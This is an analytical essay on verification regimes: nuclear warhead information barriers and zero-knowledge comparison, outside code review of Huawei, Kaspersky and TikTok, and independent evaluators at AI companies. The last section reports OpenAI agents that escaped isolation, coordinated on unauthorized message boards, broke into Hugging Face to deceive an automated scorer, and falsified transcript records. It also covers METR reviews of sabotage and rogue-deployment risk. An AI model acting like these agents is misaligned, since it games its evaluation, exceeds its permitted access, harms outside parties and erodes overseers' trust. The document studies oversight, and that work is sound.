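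The main device for this was AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). All three parties worked on the initial design, the United States paid for the device, and a Russian weapons institute in Sarov built it, according to *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes the equipment.

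Operators put a sealed container into a chamber inside a shielded room, which keeps radio signals from carrying data out. A germanium detector measures the energies of the gamma rays from the container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the right pattern shows that plutonium is present. The detector also compares the radiation from plutonium-240 and plutonium-239 in a narrow range of energies. Weapon plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, so the object passes if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.

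The third attribute is a mass of more than 2 kilograms. To measure it, the device counts neutrons with 164 tubes of helium-3 gas arranged around the container. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons almost at once, so the number of these bursts indicates the mass of plutonium-240, $m_{240}$. If $R$ is the ratio from the gamma measurement, and the small amounts of other isotopes are ignored, the total mass of plutonium is

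$$M \approx m_{240}\left(1+\frac{1}{R}\right).$$

The device needs both detectors because the neutrons alone do not give the total plutonium mass. For example, an object with 140 grams of plutonium-240 would contain about 2.1 kilograms of plutonium if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 were 0.07, but only 0.7 kilograms if it were 0.25. Only the first object would pass the mass test.

A computer inside the shielded room compares the results with the thresholds. Fiber-optic cables carry the outcome to a control panel with three pairs of red and green lamps, one pair for each attribute. The system shuts down if anyone opens a door during a secret measurement.

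The thresholds have to stay fixed. If inspectors could change the mass threshold between measurements of the same object, they could find its mass by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten yes/no answers would narrow a range of one kilogram to about one gram. The restricted chemical test described earlier has no such adjustable threshold, since it only reports whether a listed chemical is present.

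### Why the initiative never took effect

By November 2001, the United States and Russia were close to a model verification agreement. Shea blames the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin for stopping it. Bush's government did not support the disarmament steps agreed at a treaty conference in 2000, which included the initiative, and Putin's was less enthusiastic than its predecessor. A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away from the project, and nobody had settled who would pay for the inspections.

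In 2002 the working group reported no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The governments declared the initiative a success and left each state to make its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. Shea later wrote that they had decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away." The working group said the new technologies would work on any form of plutonium but did not say the same of highly enriched uranium, so its claim was also narrower than the project's original aim. Shea and the lawyer Laura Rockwood still thought the framework was worth using, and wrote in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (2015) that any nuclear-armed state could adopt it after finishing the last details.

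### The demonstration at Sarov

The Russian institute completed AVNG after the initiative had ended and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere because the device was in a secure area. They talked to the operators by telephone and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's work.

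They took simple precautions against a prerecorded video. Each morning they gave the Russians an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at a set time, and once chose which plutonium source to measure next.

The table shows the lights that each source should have produced. Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement gave the correct pattern.

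| Source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |
| Imitator with no plutonium, emitting neutrons and gamma rays | Red | Red | Red |

The device had an open mode, which displayed the full data for unclassified test sources, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. The Russians measured only one plutonium source in secure mode, the one that should have failed two of the three tests. They also opened doors, cut the power and pressed the emergency button, and the system shut down each time as designed.

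The demonstration is good evidence that the device could distinguish very different sources, but weaker evidence that it could handle borderline cases. The Russians had made a fourth source with 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but the account of the three days includes no measurement of it. The Americans also had to trust that the machine in the video contained only what the Russians said it did. But in an earlier American demonstration, Russian visitors were in the building and could examine the equipment up close afterward, as *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records.

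### Trusting the device

Certification is the host's check that the device leaks nothing, and authentication is the inspectors' check that its lights match what is in the container. Either would be fairly easy alone. Doing both is hard, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), because each side wants to be the last to examine the device before it is used. Inspectors who went last could hide a recorder in it, and a host that went last could alter it to show green for a fake warhead.

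Pitts (2009), in *Challenge Measurements for Authentication*, calls such an alteration a hidden switch. The host could use it to pass off worthless objects as weapon material and keep the real material. The information barrier would then hide the switch along with the secrets. A sealed device for checking AI hardware would have the same problem. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host had an extra advantage because each device had to be made in the country that would use it. In 2001 Shea called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task.

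One remedy is for both sides to design the device together, so that each understands every part and neither can add a component the other cannot explain. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) thought AVNG showed that adversaries could do this. It helped that they had only three attributes to measure and had agreed from the start that all three needed protection. American and Russian experts met twice a year in the early stages and spoke every month. But the work took far too long, and many of the people involved left before it was finished. MacArthur and colleagues also point out that AVNG was not a true joint development. Even a device that matches a shared design on paper can contain an altered chip.

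Random choice helps with that. The host builds several identical units and certifies them all. The inspectors then choose one for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. Suppose that the host builds $n$ units and secretly alters $r$ of them, and that the inspectors take $t$ home and recognize any alteration they find there. The host gets away with cheating only if the unit in use is altered and all the units taken home are honest. The probability of this is

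$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-r}{t}}{\binom{n-1}{t}}.$$

If the inspectors take home one of ten units, the host does best by altering five, and succeeds 28 percent of the time. If they take home four, the host does best by altering two, and succeeds 11 percent of the time. A state with much to lose might not accept either risk.

But these figures depend on the inspectors recognizing an alteration, which may be very hard in a modern chip. They must also make sure nobody tampers with the chosen unit while it waits in the host's building. Seals and constant monitoring can help, but MacArthur and colleagues warn that the procedure could become cumbersome and expensive.

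The inspectors can also test the device on objects whose contents they know. For AVNG, this means several kilograms of plutonium, which the host owns and handles. The host therefore knows when a test is happening and could turn off the hidden switch until it is over. AVNG had sensors that recognized test containers by grooves cut in their sides, and it could enter open mode only when it detected these grooves. In the secure-mode test at Sarov, the Russians filled in the groove so that the device would treat the source as secret. This was a better test of the machine, but the operators still knew what was in the container. MacArthur and colleagues found it difficult to imagine how inspectors could put a trusted source into the device without the host knowing which one it was. Artificial electronic pulses could replace the plutonium, but they would not test the detectors.

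*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposes supplying the equipment and its built-in software separately. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes a method that exposes a detector to a varied sequence of inputs and compares its responses with those expected from an untampered one. In a trial with a gamma-ray detector, the method revealed two kinds of tampering. This is promising, but a state could tamper in ways the researchers did not test.

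### The exercises by Britain and Norway

A country without nuclear weapons has little reason to trust a device that two nuclear powers built for each other. In 2007 Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began developing an information barrier with Britain. The two countries describe this as the first collaboration of its kind (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010).

Britain and Norway tested it in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid any risk of spreading weapon secrets. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of Torland, which had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania sent to watch it dismantle one. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

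Each country had built a battery-powered prototype from the same design, using ordinary commercial electronics. A germanium detector measured the gamma rays, and the device showed a green or red light and then erased the data. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and they could take the original away to examine. Afterward, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the data.

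The inspectors used the barrier at four points as the bomb was taken apart, and it gave the right answer each time. They also put glue mixed with glitter on the seals and photographed the random pattern, so that the host could not swap a seal unnoticed. They reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. But the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment during the exercise. Seals also peeled off painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements without supervision.

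A later exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, was less successful. Britain was the host and Norway the inspector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the hosts were told to put security first and not to volunteer help. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The Norwegians left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process, and could not work out how the hosts might fool the radiation detector or how to prevent it. The two countries were friendly and both wanted the inspection to work, so a rival's inspectors would probably do no better under the same restrictions, even with a perfect device.

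In 2012 the two countries tested the barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then modified it to make the results more accurate. They also wrote two versions of the software, one in a high-level programming language and one in a language much closer to machine code, to see which was easier to check. In 2015 they still described the device as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

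### Comparing warheads without measuring them

The 2009 inspectors could not confirm that the object they followed had ever been an Odin bomb. The two governments called this the initialization problem. An attribute test cannot solve it, because a state could cast 3 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium into a plain lump, get three green lights and keep its warheads. That loophole was acceptable under the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to take plutonium out of military use, but would not be under a treaty that limits the number of warheads.

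Inspectors could instead compare each object with a warhead they already trust. A normal device would have to record the trusted warhead's radiation pattern, which is secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the pattern. The method is based on the zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography that lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else.

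Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number, $N$, without telling him what it is. She secretly puts $100-N$ marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket. If both buckets end up with 100 marbles, he knows the cups matched, but not how many marbles they held.

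To check a claimed warhead, the host fires neutrons through it at a set of detectors. Dense material stops more neutrons than light material, so each detector's count depends on the warhead's design. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference between its count for the trusted warhead and an agreed total. The table uses invented counts for three detectors and a total of 5,000, which is the figure Glaser (2015) gives for a simulation.

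| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted warhead (secret) | 1,500 | 600 | 2,250 |
| Preload (secret) | 3,500 | 4,400 | 2,750 |
| Total the inspectors see for a genuine warhead | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fake with lighter metal in the middle | 1,500 | 900 | 2,250 |
| Total the inspectors see for the fake | 5,000 | 5,300 | 5,000 |

In practice the counts vary randomly. With an average of 5,000, the typical variation is $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71, so an excess of 300 is very unlikely to be chance. The variation does not give away the secret either. If the preload and the later exposure both follow the usual statistics of random counts, called the Poisson distribution, their sum follows it too:

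$$\text{Poisson}(5000-\mu)+\text{Poisson}(\mu)=\text{Poisson}(5000).$$

The secret count $\mu$ has disappeared from the result. The inspectors see only noise around a number they knew in advance.

The host could try to cheat by preloading one set of detectors to match the fake, with 4,100 instead of 4,400 at the second detector. To catch this, the inspectors choose which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the object under test. If they put the altered set behind the trusted warhead, its second detector will read 4,700 and the other set's will read 5,300. The host has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, so the chance of being caught within $k$ rounds, each with new preloads, is $1-(1/2)^k$, or about 97 percent for five rounds.

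The method protects an honest host only if the objects match. A failed test shows where they differ and by how much. If the host places a genuine warhead slightly off center, or if two warheads of the same type differ slightly because of how they were made, the inspectors may learn something about the design.

### Later experiments and remaining doubts

The evidence in the 2014 proposal came from calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with gel detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. These detectors have no electronics, so the host cannot reprogram them after the inspectors make their choice, and the inspectors cannot use a hidden circuit to read the preload. The test objects were ordinary metal, so the experiment supports the principle but does not show how well the method would work on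 a warhead.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes using slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. In simulations, this could distinguish hollow spheres without revealing their shape or enrichment to the inspectors. Sandia's CONFIDANTE system makes the comparison while the inspectors watch and does not need preloaded detectors, according to R&D World, so the host has one less secret to prepare and guard.

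These methods reduce the need to trust electronics, but inspectors still have to trust the rest of the procedure. In a talk in Beijing, *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, Sandia researcher Marleau (2015) said that certification and authentication apply to the whole system, not only the hardware. Inspectors need to know that a relevant measurement took place, because the host might, for example, put something in the neutron beam that hides a difference between the objects.

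Inspectors also need a genuine warhead to compare with. If the host supplies a fake as the reference and matching fakes for testing, the fakes will all pass. Inspectors could choose the reference from a missile on active duty, since a state that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defenses. They would then have to keep that warhead sealed and under watch at one of the host's military sites for as long as they wanted to use it.

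## Outside review of Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok software

Foreign software is harder to inspect than a warhead detector. The detector is one small device that an inspector can take apart, while the software may have millions of lines of code, which the company can replace overnight. The Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei, the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky and ByteDance, the Chinese company that built the video app TikTok, have all tried to reassure suspicious governments by letting outsiders read their code. None succeeded. Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, and the United States banned Kaspersky and made ByteDance give up control of TikTok's American business.

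### The Huawei laboratory in Banbury

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In 2010 it agreed with the British government to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened that November in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the center, paid for it and employed its staff, but the staff's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ also sponsored their security clearances, at the level required of intelligence officers. The managing director who retired in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. A GCHQ official chaired the panel that chose his successor, and Huawei ratified the choice.

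After a parliamentary committee asked for stronger supervision, the government created the Oversight Board in 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was his deputy, and most members came from the government. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters. In their first audit, they found no major problem, but Huawei's British management had been setting the center's staff bonuses without consulting its managers.

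The Board published detailed findings and said it did not need a confidential annex. Its members, who included Huawei executives, agreed on each report unanimously. Some of the conclusions about Huawei's products were very damaging, and the executives' acceptance of them makes them more credible.

The review also put Huawei at some risk. Anyone who knows of an unrepaired flaw can use it to break in, and GCHQ spies on foreign communications as well as protecting British ones. The center normally told Huawei, the government and the network operators about a flaw at the same time. In 2019 it found a flaw so serious that it delayed giving Huawei the full details until Britain could protect itself.

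### Matching the reviewed code to the running code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Reading the source code is useful only if it produced the binary in the network. To check this, reviewers compile the source themselves. If $S$ is the source code, $E$ the build environment (the compiler, its settings and the other tools) and $B$ the binary that the company distributes, they want to confirm that

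$$\text{build}(S,E)=B.$$

The Board called this binary equivalence. It accepted small differences if someone could explain them. For example, a build may record when it ran.

Huawei had trouble reproducing its own builds, which the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* attributes to the environment $E$. Huawei's build virtual machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could give different results from the same source. Components labeled as the same version differed significantly. When a rebuilt binary failed to match, reviewers could not easily tell whether the cause was a disorderly build process or a hidden change.

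| Report | Matching code | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Not yet a prominent issue | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | Huawei can rebuild one of four pilot products reliably | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2019 | Impractical on a useful scale | Limited assurance, with "serious and systematic defects" |
| 2020 | Eight builds match, but as a special project | Limited assurance |
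| 2021 | Eight builds meet the standard, and Huawei promises the same for all new official releases | "No overall improvement" in quality |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* was still favorable. Its *Annual Report 2018* lowered the level of assurance, partly because of the matching problem and partly because Huawei relied on outside software that its maker would stop supporting while the equipment was still in use. One version did match, but no British operator could install it because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

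A match would also leave some doubts. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could secretly add a back door to a program whose source code looked innocent. If the reviewers and the company both used that compiler, their binaries would match and both would contain the back door. The Board also pointed out that reviewers can't tell from a match whether the code is any good.

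Much of the code was bad. The center reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. In the software for one mobile base station, it found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A later release had only six copies, but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which a reviewer who saw the safe name might miss.

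The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that by then supervised the work, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. Huawei (2019), a response by the company's rotating chairman, went much further, claiming that the 2019 report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no back doors. The NCSC's opinion covered only the defects the center had found, and could not have cleared all of Huawei's equipment, since the center could not yet show that it had read the code the equipment was running. A careful spy might also plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.

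The technical review worked better than its gloomy conclusions suggest. Fewer than 40 people found serious problems and got some of them repaired. However, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* says that one set of repairs introduced another major problem and that the NCSC required Huawei to rewrite the code.

### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020, ministers decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network but let it supply some of the rest. They already knew that its code was poor and that the United States had put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019. The NCSC thought it could manage the effects of the blacklisting.

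In May 2020, the United States went further and restricted Huawei's use of American technology to make chips anywhere in the world. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products and warned, in advice quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, that this would make oversight "significantly more challenging, and potentially impossible." On 14 July the UK government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027, according to its announcement *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. The Oversight Board had no input into either decision.

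The UK government's later legal order, the *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction*, supports this official explanation. It specifically bars operators from using equipment whose manufacture or supply chain changed because of the American rule, except in fixed fiber networks. But ministers were also under heavy pressure from the Trump administration and from members of their own party, who had wanted Huawei out before the rule changed. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered. The center had not reported a Chinese back door, and the new danger came from products it had not yet seen.

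Because Huawei owned the center, the American blacklist covered it too, and it had trouble buying testing tools. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* explains that the center moved in November 2020 to a new company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, to escape the restrictions. The 2021 report was the last one made public for at least two years. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a newspaper report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had stopped publication. The center kept working, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

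### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

Antivirus software needs to be able to read almost every file on a computer, send suspicious ones to its maker and install updates several times a day. In September 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products because it feared that Russia could exploit this access with or without the company's help.

The following month, Kaspersky acknowledged that in 2014 its software had copied secret American hacking tools from a home computer in the United States. The company said the software had flagged the tools as malicious, as it was designed to, and that its chief executive had ordered the copy deleted. American newspapers reported that Russian spies had used Kaspersky's software to find such material. Reading the source code could not resolve the dispute, because uploading a suspicious file was a normal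 function and the dispute was about who saw the file afterward.

Kaspersky responded with its Global Transparency Initiative. In November 2018, it began processing European customers' suspicious files in Zurich, and by late 2020 it had moved this work there for customers in the United States, Canada and several other countries. It also opened a center in Zurich, and later others around the world, where governments and business customers could read its source code, updates and detection rules. Visitors could rebuild a program and compare it with the version on sale. An accounting firm audited how the company developed and released its virus updates.

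These measures gave outsiders a real chance to find a back door in the versions they examined, but Kaspersky's antivirus receives new instructions later the same day. The move to Zurich put the files under Swiss jurisdiction, but a server's location does not determine who can log in to it, and the company's headquarters stayed in Moscow.

In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans and from updating existing copies after 29 September. The department cited Russia's legal power over the company, Kaspersky's access to customers' data and its ability to install malicious software or withhold updates. It concluded that nothing short of a ban would be enough. Kaspersky said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, and accused the department of acting on theoretical concerns instead of examining the products.

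Kaspersky was right that the ban did not depend on a flaw in its code. That September, many American customers found that its software had removed itself and installed another company's antivirus, UltraAV. Kaspersky said it had arranged this to keep them protected and had told them by email. The switch was apparently harmless, but it showed that the danger was more than theoretical in one respect, because the company could put an entirely different program on its customers' computers.

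### Oracle and TikTok

TikTok's American critics worried mainly that China might obtain data about the app's roughly 170 million American users or secretly change which videos they saw. In 2022, ByteDance offered the government a draft agreement, and TikTok began to carry out much of it under the name Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary would control the users' data. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data, inspect the source code, compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. The government would be able to shut TikTok down if the company broke certain terms.

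Having Oracle compile the app was a good way to avoid the problem at Banbury, because a reviewer who builds the binary from code it has inspected does not need to check that the code matches a binary built by someone else. Oracle would also have examined updates before they reached users, which visitors to Kaspersky's centers could not do.

The amount of code made TikTok hard to review. Government lawyers told a federal appeals court in 2024 that TikTok had two billion lines of code, that Oracle expected to need three years to review them, and that programmers changed the code about 1,000 times a day. At that rate, they would make more than a million changes before Oracle finished. TikTok could reply that reviewers need not read every line with equal care, and that they could restrict what the software could send abroad. But even with the code, reviewers might learn how the recommendation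 system ranks videos without being able to tell whether someone had adjusted it to favor Beijing.

It is unclear what Oracle established, because it published nothing comparable to the British reports. Oracle was also less independent than it looked, because TikTok was such an important customer that Oracle warned investors in 2024 that losing it could hurt revenue.

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. Some of the distrust came from the company's conduct. ByteDance had admitted in December 2022 that employees improperly obtained data on American journalists while looking for the source of leaks. The Justice Department also argued that the draft agreement would still let some data flow to China and that the government could not detect every breach. Its case rested on what China could order ByteDance to do. The department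 had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, and it did not claim that Oracle had found such manipulation. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the danger to users' data.

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law while his administration arranged a deal, which closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture took over the American app's data, content rules and security. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent, and its TikTok companies kept the advertising and online shopping businesses.

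The settlement gave mostly American owners control of the app, which a code review could not do. But the joint venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data in Oracle's cloud. The law forbids the two companies to cooperate in operating such an algorithm, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had questioned whether a license would leave the new company dependent on ByteDance. Oracle still reviews the code, but it now owns part of the joint venture. That may be acceptable to Washington, which mainly wanted Americans in charge, but a foreign government that wanted a neutral opinion would have less reason to accept Oracle's review.

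### Updates and orders from the home state

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and Russian law also gives the security services wide powers over companies. A reviewer can find that a program is clean today without knowing what the state will require its maker to do next year. On this view, code review did not address the main risk for any of the three companies.

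Outside review can offer some protection against a government's orders to a company, although it offers little in the cases of Kaspersky and TikTok. Such an order has to reach the customer through some route, such as an altered update or an employee with access to the data. If an independent reviewer builds every update and holds the digital key that devices require to install it, the company cannot send out a back door without getting it past the reviewer. The reviewer could still miss it, especially in an urgent security fix that leaves little time for review. Huawei's case was also partly a technical failure, since for years its build process kept reviewers from confirming that the code they had read was the code in its products.

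A reviewer can block a harmful update, but it has no comparable defense against a company that stops supplying updates, because it usually lacks the people and knowledge to write the repairs itself. The Commerce Department listed the risk of withheld updates among the dangers of Kaspersky's software. The department's ban then cut off the updates, giving American customers about 100 days to find another supplier.

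## Outside evaluators at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The leading American AI companies have let outsiders examine their models and internal records. These evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and whether it might act against its developer's wishes. Most of them are American or British, which differs from the case of Huawei, whose code Britain examined because the company was Chinese.

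### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. In December 2024, the two institutes published joint results for OpenAI's o1. It solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best other model tested. The institutes warned that their time was limited and that longer testing might have found more.

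Outside evaluators gained more access in 2025. In September, OpenAI said that the British institute had been testing its protections against biological misuse since May, using unreleased prototypes and models with some protections removed, and had reported more than a dozen weaknesses. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that confidential testing can improve a product, though the account comes from OpenAI itself. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it published outside testers' findings on key risks "where possible and relevant," which let OpenAI choose what to publish.

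Private evaluators also work under such restrictions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it had access to the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR found that its main result, an estimate of how long a software task the model could complete, depended heavily on how METR scored the runs.

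A right to approve a whole post gives a company more power than a right to remove secrets from it, because the company can delay or block a conclusion that reveals nothing confidential. METR disclosed the approval condition at the top of its post, so readers could at least take it into account.

### Reviews of the companies' own risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its Claude models are safe. A review in October 2025 covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning deliberate harm by a model. According to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, a draft critique by its own staff, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR broadly agreed that the risk was low, but warned that its review methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

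In May 2026, METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its latest model. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about a sixth of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. METR (2026) also criticized the survey's wording and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR did not claim that the risk was high.

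METR's criticism shows that a reviewer who depends on a company for access can still contradict it publicly. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

Early in 2026, METR also tried a review covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read unpublished evidence, and METR wrote a private report for each. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over it.

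METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" by running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. According to PulseAugur's *METR* (2026), an automated news summary, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but it could not have survived serious countermeasures. METR's detailed findings for the host companies and reasoned conclusion for everyone else were close to what a neutral certifier might provide, although all four companies had volunteered.

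### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August 2026. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another American nonprofit. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

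The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a broader pattern or how well OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and its own systems remained compromised after 13 July.

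OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, some of them duplicates, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The second set was much better evidence, because the first was based on OpenAI's idea of the attack and could have left out agents that did something unexpected.

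The investigators then checked for gaps. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. If 5 percent of the messages had come from agents missing from the files, the chance of drawing none of those messages would have been

$$0.95^{100}\approx 0.6\%.$$

The investigators concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This check could reveal missing transcripts but not messages missing from the copy of the board that OpenAI had supplied. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased model that had driven most of the attack.

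They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could deceive it.

OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the investigators' account except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said that the text noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One marked gap concerned how the unreleased model was trained and used. Marking gaps is a useful compromise because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. But it works only if the company agrees to the description of what is missing or lets the investigators say that no agreement was possible.

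The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. At least 7 percent of the transcripts also contained records the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

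The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI used the investigators' work in its analysis and hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them thought they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Evaluators depend on employees to find out which records to request, and whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators.

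### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted AI companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every leading AI company should have embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals.

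Amodei also admitted that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An independent evaluator with employee-like access could see what the company had left out. The same day, 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give evaluators such access (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

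Six days later, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. Accenture therefore does not meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other major business with the companies they assess.

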